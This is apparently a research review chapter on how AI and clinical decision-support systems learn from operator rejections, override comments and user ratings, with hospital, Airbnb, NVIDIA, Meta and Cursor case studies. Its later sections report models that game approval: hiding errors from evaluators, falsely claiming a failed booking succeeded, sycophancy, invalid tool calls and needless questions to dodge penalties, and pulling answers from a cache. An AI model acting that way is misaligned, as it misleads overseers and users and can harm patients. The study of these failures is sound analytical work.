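| Rules ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
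| Share of comments that a trained classifier flagged | 17 | 0.738 |

The rules that drew the most comments were less likely than average to be faulty. Across the whole list, ranking rules by how often they drew comments was about as good as chance at identifying faulty ones. This is probably because clinicians also use the comment box to record ordinary exceptions, so a correct rule that fires for many exceptional patients will collect many comments.

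The classifier learned which words suggested a problem from ten labelled comments per rule. Its advantage over counting may be somewhat exaggerated, because the reviewer who labelled those comments also judged the rules. Partners still dropped the classifier, because it found only one more faulty rule than the list of angry words did, and the comments were so short (25 characters on average) that staff could read all of them every day.

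The study above counted comments, so it does not directly test override rates. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined override rates for about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than 30 experts discussed the eight of these whose numbers were steady, all overridden at least 86% of the time. Four of the eight existed to meet regulatory or documentation requirements, so the hospital could not simply turn them off. Another prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, and fired if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

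Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, which led the team to investigate. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. The override counts alone could not explain the rise, but interviews with clinical staff pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 at around that time.

An AI system that rates a recommendation lower after every rejection relies on the same kind of count, so it would learn to stop giving a legally required reminder as readily as a wrong one. Some hospitals go further and train models to predict which alerts clinicians will dismiss, so that the software can hide them. A later section covers this practice.

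### Reading every comment

Partners HealthCare, now called Mass General Brigham, kept up the daily reading, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville set up a similar process. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) report in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* that the two organisations collected 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022. Their abstract gives the period as 30 months, but the dates span 41. Clinicians commented on about 1.3% of alerts. They could also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face and explain the choice, which produced another 2,639 comments. A frowning face without an explanation was no use to the team, because it could mean anything from a faulty alert to a general dislike of the software.

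The fastest repair was to an alert meant to warn anaesthetists about patients on monoamine oxidase inhibitors, which can interact dangerously with drugs used in surgery. Someone had temporarily set it to fire for every adult to make it easier to screenshot, and this version went live by mistake. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the alert within four hours, by which time it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters.

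Another alert warned that a patient having heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker. One user commented that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The patient had taken carvedilol, which was missing from the software's list of beta blockers. After the team added it, the alert fired 97% less often. Aaron and colleagues had described the same omission in a different alert several years earlier, so repairing one rule evidently doesn't repair another that uses a separate drug list.

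When one of the organisations introduced sepsis warnings, clinicians kept objecting that their patients did not have sepsis. The team decided that the main problem was the lack of any explanation, so it added the risk factors, vital signs and test results that had triggered each warning. Clinicians then seemed to find the warnings more useful, even though they appeared as often as before. A model trained on the objections alone could easily have learned to warn about sepsis less often.

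In another case, the team contacted a clinician who had called an alert unhelpful. The alert prompted doctors to assign each patient to a primary team, but the clinician's small hospital had no such teams. The organisation turned the alert off at that hospital and kept it elsewhere. In Singh and colleagues' terms this was a protocol override, but the team learned that only by asking the clinician.

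Mass General Brigham's team spends about an hour each working day on the comments, and up to another half hour investigating cases. This work has not prevented bad alerts from going live. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an alert that passed through several stages of committee review and then fired 1,866 times in five days. Clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time, and the organisation removed it within ten days.

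### Software that reads comments and writes rules

Language models could take over some of the reading. In an early test, *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), two doctors and OpenAI's GPT-4 separately summarised the comments on eight Vanderbilt alerts. Five experts rated the 24 summaries, and five of the eight best were GPT-4's. The experts also found GPT-4's summaries more complete and useful than the doctors', but the study did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts.

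In *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to sort comments on a Stanford Hospital alert about deteriorating patients. The model's sorting matched a human coder's for 82–83% of the comments (kappa 0.76 to 0.78). Agreement was much lower when the researchers uploaded the comments as a spreadsheet instead of pasting them in as text. Most of the comments described the patient or the team's response, so the test shows that the model can sort clinical notes but doesn't show that it can find faulty rules.

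Some companies also let software revise the rules. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that audits waybills (shipping documents) while human auditors continue to review every case. Software groups the system's errors, and when it finds five similar ones, it revises the rules, usually one or two of them, and tests the revision on past cases. Requiring five errors helps prevent a single mistaken correction from changing the rules, but it would have delayed the carvedilol repair, which began with one comment. When the developers let a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decide 13–20% of cases, accuracy was lower on all three of their test sets than with the rules alone.

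*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) follows comments through a similar process at GA technologies, a Japanese company. A system called Kleene turns programmers' comments on colleagues' code into rules, which an AI reviewer applies to later code. As with override reasons, this requires drawing a general rule from one remark, although the comments are not overrides of an AI system. Over 65 days, the AI reviewer had an opportunity to use 464 rules. It cited 259 of them at least once, and 94 led to a recorded change in the code.

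Citation counts were also misleading. Asada and colleagues read 79 further comments that cited 12 of the rules, and 45 of those comments requested no change. Some cited a rule only to note that the code already met the rule's aim.

The rules also contained much that no programmer had written. The AI reviewer cited 56 different clauses of those 12 rules as reasons for its comments. Only two were explicit in the original remarks, 38 added conditions to something in them, and 16 had no identifiable source. One programmer had suggested setting a maximum and minimum number of items in a list. The rule added a warning about the processing load of long lists, and two months later the AI reviewer applied that warning to a different kind of code.

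The additions were not necessarily harmful. In a small test on ten pieces of code, each with a known problem, a model fully identified three problems without help, eight with the programmer's original comment and ten with the extracted rule. The difference between eight and ten could be due to chance. Whoever approves such rules has to read the finished rule, because little of its text appears in the original comment.

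### Retraining on support agents' feedback

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe how Airbnb retrained a system that helps its customer support agents (people, in this case). The system searches about 10,000 documents, passes the best matches to a language model and offers the agent two draft replies. In the trial, 40 agents gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases during their normal work. For each case, they recorded:

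- which draft they preferred, and by how much
- whether they used a draft, with their reasons in free text
- which of the retrieved documents were relevant
- what information the system had missed

Each step took a median of one to two minutes. At about 11 cases a day, that comes to roughly an hour per agent, although Zhao and colleagues say these agents stayed about as productive as their peers.

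The team compared the original system with versions trained on this live feedback and on older annotations that people had made offline.

| Measure | Original system | Trained on offline annotations | Trained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents that the search placed in its top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
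| Helpfulness of the reply | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between the model's and the agent's citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Agents preferred the retrained model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the original's in 33%, and they adopted drafts 4.5% more often. Updates took weeks instead of three months. But the offline annotations alone produced between 41% and 70% of each gain in the table. The rest may be partly an artefact, because the test labels came from the same agents as the training labels. A later section examines this flaw.

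The company used a language model to filter out feedback that conflicted with what agents did, such as when an agent rejected a draft for its formatting and then used the same formatting in the reply. This removed 14.3% of the training examples for the search and 34.5% of those for the drafting model. Filtering raised the share of relevant documents found from 0.670 to 0.708 and the citation score from 0.112 to 0.131, but had little effect on helpfulness or correctness. A hospital could similarly compare a pharmacist's stated reason with the order that followed.

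Training on what agents preferred also made the model worse at citing the right documents. When the team used only the pairs in which an agent had rated one draft clearly better, the helpfulness score, an estimate of how much agents would like a reply, rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the examples in which the agent had also adopted the draft, helpfulness reached just 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137. Agents may check a reply more carefully when they are about to send it to a customer.

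None of these experiments isolates the effect of the written reasons. The team varied the filter, the choice of preference data, the mix of old and new examples and the underlying model, but never compared training with and without the written reasons. The appendices describe training on preferences, relevance labels and material that agents supplied, without specifying whether or how the written reasons were used. The clicks and the selected documents could account for all the gains.

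The benefit was also much smaller for a stronger model. Feedback raised the helpfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.379 to 0.606, but it raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter one only from 0.632 to 0.644. Today's models are stronger still, so they may gain less from this kind of training.

### Retraining on very little feedback

NVIDIA had far less feedback. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an assistant that answers questions for the company's more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom use it each week. In three months, users clicked thumbs up 729 times and thumbs down 495 times, or roughly one rating for every 20 questions.

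The team looked for the causes of the 495 complaints. In 26 cases, the system had sent the question to the wrong component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays. In about 3% of cases, the system had reworded the question badly before searching, as when it took "RESS" to mean "Resource" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". The team retrained the models responsible for these two kinds of error, which left 91.5% of the complaints unaddressed.

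Retraining made routing faster but no more accurate. A fine-tuned model about a tenth the size of the one it replaced still chose the right component 96% of the time, and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. For rewording, the team had only four suitable examples of real errors and used a larger model to generate 5,000 synthetic ones from them. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the test questions came from the same synthetic set, so they were probably variations on those four errors. Shukla and colleagues do not report whether users complained less afterwards.

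Meta asked developers for written criticism of an AI reviewer's comments on about 1,500 code changes (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025, *A Note on Code Quality Score*). The developers were more willing to criticise one comment than to compare two. The team then trained a second model on the criticisms to judge the reviewer's comments. This model correctly predicted developers' thumbs up or down 62% of the time, compared with 56% before this training. With only 200 test cases, that difference could be chance.

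Meta then used the judge, along with handwritten rules, to filter what developers saw. The share of reported problems that were valid rose from 13.5% to 78.2%, but the share of known problems that the system found fell from 9.3% to 1.2%, or about two to four problems in the whole test set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used for both jobs without special training, found 11.5% of the known problems, and 51.6% of its reports were valid. Because the filtered system reports so few problems, developers have little to reject, and a low rejection rate would be weak evidence that it works well.

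### Repairing rules and retraining models

The hospital teams found the missing beta blocker from one comment and corrected the anaesthesia alert in four hours, whereas retraining at Airbnb took weeks and thousands of annotated cases. But fixing a system by hand depends on staff who understand both the software and the work it supports, and Rubins and colleagues warn that hospitals with fewer resources may struggle to copy their process.

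Retraining would have hidden most of the hospital faults without fixing them. These faults included an out-of-date test result, an incomplete drug list, a word in a field meant for numbers, an alert that gave no explanation and another that made no sense at a small hospital. The misread acronym at NVIDIA looks similar, since a glossary entry for "RESS" would probably have fixed it. Airbnb's search was a better candidate for retraining, because nobody could write down a rule for choosing the eight most relevant documents out of 10,000.

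None of these studies tried both methods on the same system, and they measured success differently. The hospitals mostly counted alerts. A 97% drop is an improvement only if the alert still fires for patients who really have missed their beta blocker, since turning the alert off would have produced a 100% drop. Rubins and colleagues do not report checking whether the alert still fired for those patients and whether they then got the drug.

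Airbnb measured what its agents thought of the replies, but Zhao and colleagues leave customer satisfaction and the time taken to resolve a case for future work. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Airbnb system, which takes notes during a conversation and learns from agents' edits. Agents handled cases 3% faster with it than with software that summarised in bulk. However, that comparison is between two ways of taking notes, so it does not show how much of the time saved was due to learning from the edits.

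## Learning to avoid rejection instead of being correct

Suppose a hospital trains its drug recommendation system to get as few rejections as possible. If pharmacists rejected every wrong recommendation and no right ones, the system could lower its rejection rate only by being right more often. Real pharmacists miss some errors and reject some sound advice, so the system can also lower the rate by means other than being right more often. This is *rejection avoidance*. It doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that drew fewer rejections, whatever the reason.

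### What goes into a rejection rate

In the notation used earlier, *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, and the operator rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones and *f* of the right ones. The rejection rate is

$$R = (1-a)\,d + a f$$

Suppose 20% of recommendations are wrong, and pharmacists reject 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 recommendations, they reject 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones, so the rejection rate is 20%.

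| Change to the system | Rejection rate | Wrong recommendations accepted, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8 |
| It makes half as many errors | 15% | 4 |
| Pharmacists are half as likely to catch an error | 14% | 14 |
| Pharmacists reject half as many right recommendations | 16% | 8 |

The third row has the lowest rejection rate but by far the largest number of wrong recommendations reaching patients. The same pattern holds with other numbers. Halving the errors lowers the rejection rate by ½(1 − *a*)(*d* − *f*), and halving the chance of catching them lowers it by ½(1 − *a*)*d*. The second reduction is larger whenever *f* is above zero, because a pharmacist may still reject a recommendation after the system has corrected it. If an operator rejects right recommendations at a higher rate than wrong ones, greater accuracy raises the rejection rate.

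A system can therefore get fewer rejections by making its errors harder to see, or by making the same mistakes as the person checking it. If a pharmacist is confidently wrong about 10 patients in every 100, a perfectly accurate system would get 10 rejections, while a system that always gave the pharmacist's own answer would get none and be wrong about those 10 patients.

The system can also avoid rejection by giving pharmacists fewer recommendations to judge. Suppose 40 of the 100 cases are hard and contain 16 of the 20 errors. If the system responds to all 40 with a question instead of a recommendation, pharmacists judge only 60 recommendations and reject about 8 of them. The rejection rate falls from 20% to 13%, although none of the remaining recommendations has improved.

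Reducing how often operators reject correct recommendations can help. In Rubins and colleagues' work, clinicians seemed to find sepsis warnings more useful once the warnings listed the test results behind them. But the system can also reduce rejections by withholding correct advice that operators dislike, which the next section covers.

### Making errors harder to see

The best-known experiment on hidden errors is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained two small models of the time. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests in a set. The researchers chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

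People then judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after the training. For the reading task, 35 paid evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program.

| Task | Change in approval | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 53.3% before, 29.8% after |
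| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 59.0% before, 34.9% after |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 70.4% before, 52.1% after |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, the wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs written before training, so they had not become careless.

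However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not receive the passage at all. The model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

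They repeated the first setting in the table with full passages, a newer model and a few smaller changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain that model or repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

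Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended their work by saying that human evaluators often do have limited information. That is a fair point about hospitals, although the original paper did not mention these limits. If a system's records lack a patient's kidney result from this morning, training the system on pharmacists' rejections may make it more convincing but can hardly make it right about that patient. The corrected experiment is more encouraging, because a model with the necessary information learned to be accurate when its reward model had that information too.

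### A booking that failed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking software returns an error that the user cannot see. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error.

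After training, when a booking failed, the chatbot often told users that it had succeeded. At other times it discouraged them from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. The false claim hides the failure, and the other two responses leave the user with no booking to judge.

The researchers tried to prevent this by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie. But blocking lies made it more rewarding to avoid bad feedback by talking users out of booking. The chatbot learned to do that instead, and the filter was worse at detecting it.

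In a scenario modelled on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users gave positive feedback to harmful encouragement. After training on this feedback, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in those users but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. Average results in a hospital can similarly hide a drop in the quality of a system's work if it affects only the departments that rarely check that work.

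The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, not how often real people give it. Results were similar with other small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but all of them are now old.

Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, but may have a lot about a user. It may have a lot about an operator too. A hospital system, for example, generally has the role and department of whoever is logged in, and could learn to adapt its output to how closely that person checks it.

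### Agreeing with the overseer

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

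OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it reported no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The incident is still good evidence that approval can mislead the people who rely on it. The model did well in the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement, puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. Using acceptance as a test score after training on acceptance is a separate problem, which a later section examines.

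*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data tilts the reward model and that tilt shifts the trained model's behaviour. It warns that in high-stakes settings, uncritical agreement can validate incorrect decisions. For example, a hospital system might learn to recommend antibiotics to the doctors who like prescribing them. Those doctors would accept nearly all of its recommendations, and their patients would get antibiotics they did not need.

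*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures most directly the harm that training on approval can do. Meta's researchers used the hearts that people can add to messages from the company's chatbot, which only about 0.1% of messages get. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, which scored helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving the hearts model a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%.

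Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. These scores are also estimates from reward models. The chatbot's tone became more positive, and too much weight on hearts produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a loving goodbye gets hearts regardless of the quality of the advice before it. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because few people send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

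The reward model predicted users' reactions accurately, so poor prediction was not the cause. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But it was predicting hearts rather than whether the advice was good. A model that predicted equally accurately which recommendations pharmacists reject would have the same limitation.

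### Leaving nothing to judge

Cursor retrains Composer, its coding model, on how programmers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle in which the company converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Two of the behaviours that emerged from this training let Composer avoid penalties by giving users nothing to reject.

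One case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. At first, the training software discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer avoided the penalty it would normally receive for failing the task. It therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

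In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could not receive a penalty for code it never wrote. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Programmers often want such questions, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. The engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

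Counting the broken calls as failures put the missing attempts back into the total. A hospital could similarly report results for every 100 patients who needed a recommendation, instead of every 100 recommendations. In the earlier example, the system that asked questions in all the hard cases would then have 8 rejections and 40 patients without a recommendation, which looks much worse than a 13% rejection rate.

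A pharmacist might want the system to ask some of those 40 questions. If its latest kidney result is a year old, for example, it should ask for a new one. A question is useful if its answer can change the recommendation, and engineers can check this by looking at what the system does after it gets an answer.

Users can also stop bringing difficult cases to the system. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can score better without improving on any request, by leading users to make requests it already handles well. It might offer an easier follow-up task, or respond to hard requests in a way that discourages users from repeating them. An A/B test can then show an improvement, because each group of users has adapted to its own version of the model. If a hospital's system gives vague advice about complicated patients, doctors may ask about them less, and the rejection rate will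 fall because the remaining cases are simpler.

### Whether real users make gaming harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use creates more opportunities for gaming than training in a simulation, but argue that the gaming is less likely to succeed. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. If the reward "truly captures what users want", they argue, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and every attempt at gaming serves as a bug report.

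The weak point is the condition that the reward captures what users want. Both of Composer's tricks arose where it didn't. Engineers caught the problem with the questions by watching the editing rate, and their account doesn't credit users' complaints. Users can complain only about what they notice, and a programmer who accepts code with a hidden security flaw may be satisfied for months.

Cursor's results have the same ambiguity. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the new training increased the measure of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Those are good signs, but both figures would also improve if bugs became harder to spot. The first figure is somewhat better evidence, because code that stays in place has usually survived some use.

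The argument is stronger for tricks that work on a reward model but not on people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the chat characters in its social apps to keep users engaged. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in the live test, the number of people who engaged rose only 0.05%, and those who engaged used it 2.9% less. Training had produced replies that scored well on the reward model but didn't appeal to users, and a week of real use was enough to reveal this. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

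Live testing could not have revealed replies that also misled users, and engagement is a poor measure of whether a reply is true. Similarly, a pharmacist's rejections can reveal where a model of the pharmacist mistakenly predicts approval, but not where the pharmacist believes an incorrect recommendation.

Tracking more than one reaction may help. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single positive reaction, so that engineers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise that exploitation. A hospital might track whether the pharmacist rejects the drug, whether a doctor stops it within a week and whether anyone orders a kidney test. A confident tone could reduce rejections, but it would do little to prevent a doctor from stopping a harmful drug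 a week later.

Cursor's later models suggest that bug reports will keep coming for some time. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that one model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and that the team added rewards to discourage unwanted habits as they appeared. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor gave it artificial tasks that involved rebuilding a feature deleted from a program. In one case the model recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. These tasks used automated tests instead of users' reactions. Cursor found the workarounds with monitoring tools and observes that they became more sophisticated as the model improved.

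### Acceptance as a measure of usefulness

There is still a reasonable case for training on acceptance, because a correct answer can be unhelpful. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions about patients' records at Stanford's hospital. It argues that most tests of medical AI measure correctness and give little indication of whether clinicians will find an answer useful. Clinicians abandon tools they find irrelevant or do not trust, even accurate ones. The researchers admit that rejection is a "noisy construct" but consider it a rough measure of low usefulness.

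Between September 2025 and April 2026, clinicians had 74,729 interactions with the chatbot and rated 1,196 of them with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Removing follow-up questions, incomplete records and tests by staff left 878 ratings. The team trained a simple statistical model to predict, before the chatbot answered, whether the clinician would reject the answer. Tested on 19 weeks of later ratings, the model reached an AUC of 0.719.

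The prediction used the question, the clinician's role and department, and which of two language models would answer. Its AUC was 16.3% higher than that of a version using only the question. Without the question, the prediction was only slightly worse. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40.

Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more specific detail, while a general summary may be enough for a nurse practitioner's work. That is plausible. If it is the whole explanation, acceptance measures usefulness, and the chatbot should write differently for the two groups. But the physicians also commented on accuracy. One called an answer the worst example of false information they had seen. Another complained that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker, stents and reason for admission.

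The study did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it cannot show whether the groups' rejection rates differed because their needs differed or because some checked the answers more carefully. One rejection in 40 could mean that the chatbot made one error and the nurse practitioner caught it, or that it made eight and nurse practitioners caught only one. The questions also differed between the groups, the numbers are small, and people who rate answers may not be typical of the chatbot's users. A hospital would need to check a sample of accepted answers against the records before treating the lower rejection rate as a sign of better service.

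The researchers propose two uses for the prediction. The chatbot could decline to answer when a rejection is very likely, or it could answer with a warning or after an extra check. At the strictest setting they report, the model flagged 25 of 427 test questions, and clinicians had rejected 22 of those answers. If the chatbot had declined all 25, the rejection rate would have fallen from 39% to 36% without any improvement in the other answers. Clinicians might well be glad not to receive the 22 poor answers. But a hospital that judged the chatbot by its rejection rate would count the drop as an improvement, and cardiologists could find that the chatbot declined their questions more often than those of colleagues in other specialties.

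Extra checks avoid this problem because the clinician still gets an answer, but they need a sensible threshold. At the most sensitive setting, the model caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 answers that clinicians had accepted, so it would have sent nearly everything for checking. At a middle setting, it caught 138 rejections and flagged 125 accepted answers. Some of those 125 may have contained errors that the clinician missed, and checking those would be worthwhile too.

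### Answering the words of a reason

In one respect, written reasons make it harder for a system to learn to avoid rejection instead of being correct, because each reason names a fault that people can look for in other cases. Once a pharmacist has written "kidney function too low", engineers can check whether the system uses the latest kidney result for every patient who might get the drug, including patients whose recommendations were accepted. This check can expose errors that other pharmacists missed.

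An experiment on AI judges shows how much a written reason can help with checking. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examines reward models that compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better one. With only two options, a judge can easily pick the right answer for a bad reason. Across several models, about 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. One judge preferred the correct account of the French Revolution because of its structure and missed the historical errors in the other.

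The researchers then tried to identify the flawed critiques automatically, using 49 examples they had labelled by hand. When GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, assessed the critiques on its own, it was right 49% of the time. When it compared them with the main points of a human-written critique, it was right 86% of the time. Judges trained to match both the human critiques and the human choices were also more accurate than judges trained on the choices alone. People wrote these critiques for a training dataset, so the critiques were probably far more complete than a typical override comment.

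But a model can also game a reward for matching the person's critique. Wang and colleagues found that training tended to go wrong if the reward counted only how many of the person's points appeared in the model's critique. A model can raise that score by listing every criticism it can produce. They used a measure that also penalises points the person did not make.

A system that learns from override comments could likewise learn to address the comments without fixing the fault they describe. Suppose it still relies on last year's kidney results but begins to add "kidney function reviewed, dose appropriate" to its recommendations. Some pharmacists will believe this and stop checking. They will complain about kidneys less often, so in the formula *d* will fall while *a* stays the same. A comment may even make this easier than a bare rejection would, because it identifies the concern that the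 added sentence has to address.

This risk is greater with some training methods than with others. If the hospital uses the comment to fix its supply of laboratory data, an empty reassurance doesn't affect the fix. If the hospital trains the model towards the answer it would have given with the comment in its input, the result depends on whether the comment changed the decision about the drug or only added a sentence about kidneys.

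Engineers can check whether a system uses a patient's kidney results or only mentions them by editing a test record. They lower the latest result below the limit for the drug, change nothing else and run the system again. A system that has learned to use the result should reduce the dose or withhold the drug. If the recommendation stays the same and still includes the sentence about kidneys, the system has learned only to mention them.

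## Correct recommendations that disappear

A system can also lower its rejection rate by withholding sound advice that operators often refuse. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with an SGLT2 inhibitor, a heart failure drug. Suppose a system recommends the drug to 50 primary care clinicians, each with a patient who should have it. Fifteen prescribe it. The other 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist because they have never started anyone on the drug and doubt they could do it safely.

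A reward model that gives every clinician's choice the same weight will learn that the drug is the worse option. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting difference in reward between starting the drug and referring the patient is ln(15/35), or about −0.85. A system trained on that score stops recommending the drug, and patients go without it while they wait for a cardiologist. This is *suppression bias*, the loss of correct recommendations because many operators reject them for reasons other than their being wrong. Singh and colleagues expect it to do the most damage with complex treatments that guidelines recommend but many clinicians hesitate to start without support, which is where advice could help most.

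The main concern is lack of skill, but money and habit can have the same effect. If a practice earns a fee for each visit, referrals bring in more money by generating more visits. A referral also shifts the perceived liability to someone else. An experienced doctor may refer every heart failure patient simply because colleagues always have.

The 50 clinicians are hypothetical. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, say that some recommendations gradually disappeared in its live deployment because the clinicians overriding them lacked the skill to carry them out. They give no figures, and the company had published no validation of the framework when it appeared.

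### Weighting each clinician by skill

Their proposed cure is to give skilled clinicians more influence over the reward model. Each clinician has a skill score from 0 to 1 for each area of medicine, and the weight of that clinician's choices is

$$w = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{skill}$$

Here $b_0$ is the weight everyone gets and $b_1$ sets how much skill adds. Singh and colleagues put the skill of the 35 who rejected the drug at about 0.2. Suppose the 15 who accepted it have a skill of 0.9 and $b_1$ is 1. The effect is a weighted vote.

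| Value of $b_0$ | 35 clinicians who rejected the drug | 15 clinicians who accepted it | What the system learns to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 | 15 × 1.0 = 15 | The drug |
| 0.5 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | 15 × 1.4 = 21 | Referral |

The result depends on $b_0$, which somebody has to choose. With these skills, the drug wins only if $b_0$ is less than about a third of $b_1$. If 40 of the 50 clinicians rejected it, $b_0$ would have to be below about 0.03, and if 41 did, no positive value would be small enough. Singh and colleagues call their framework robust to suppression bias "by construction", which is too strong, and they don't recommend a value for $b_0$.

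Nobody knows the clinicians' skills in advance either. The system starts with rough guesses based on credentials and years of experience, then alternates between two steps. First, it holds the reward model fixed and estimates each clinician's skill from how well the model predicts that clinician's choices. Then it holds the skills fixed and retrains the reward model with the new weights. Singh and colleagues suggest updating the skills weekly and the reward model monthly. The first step is circular, and the next section examines that problem.

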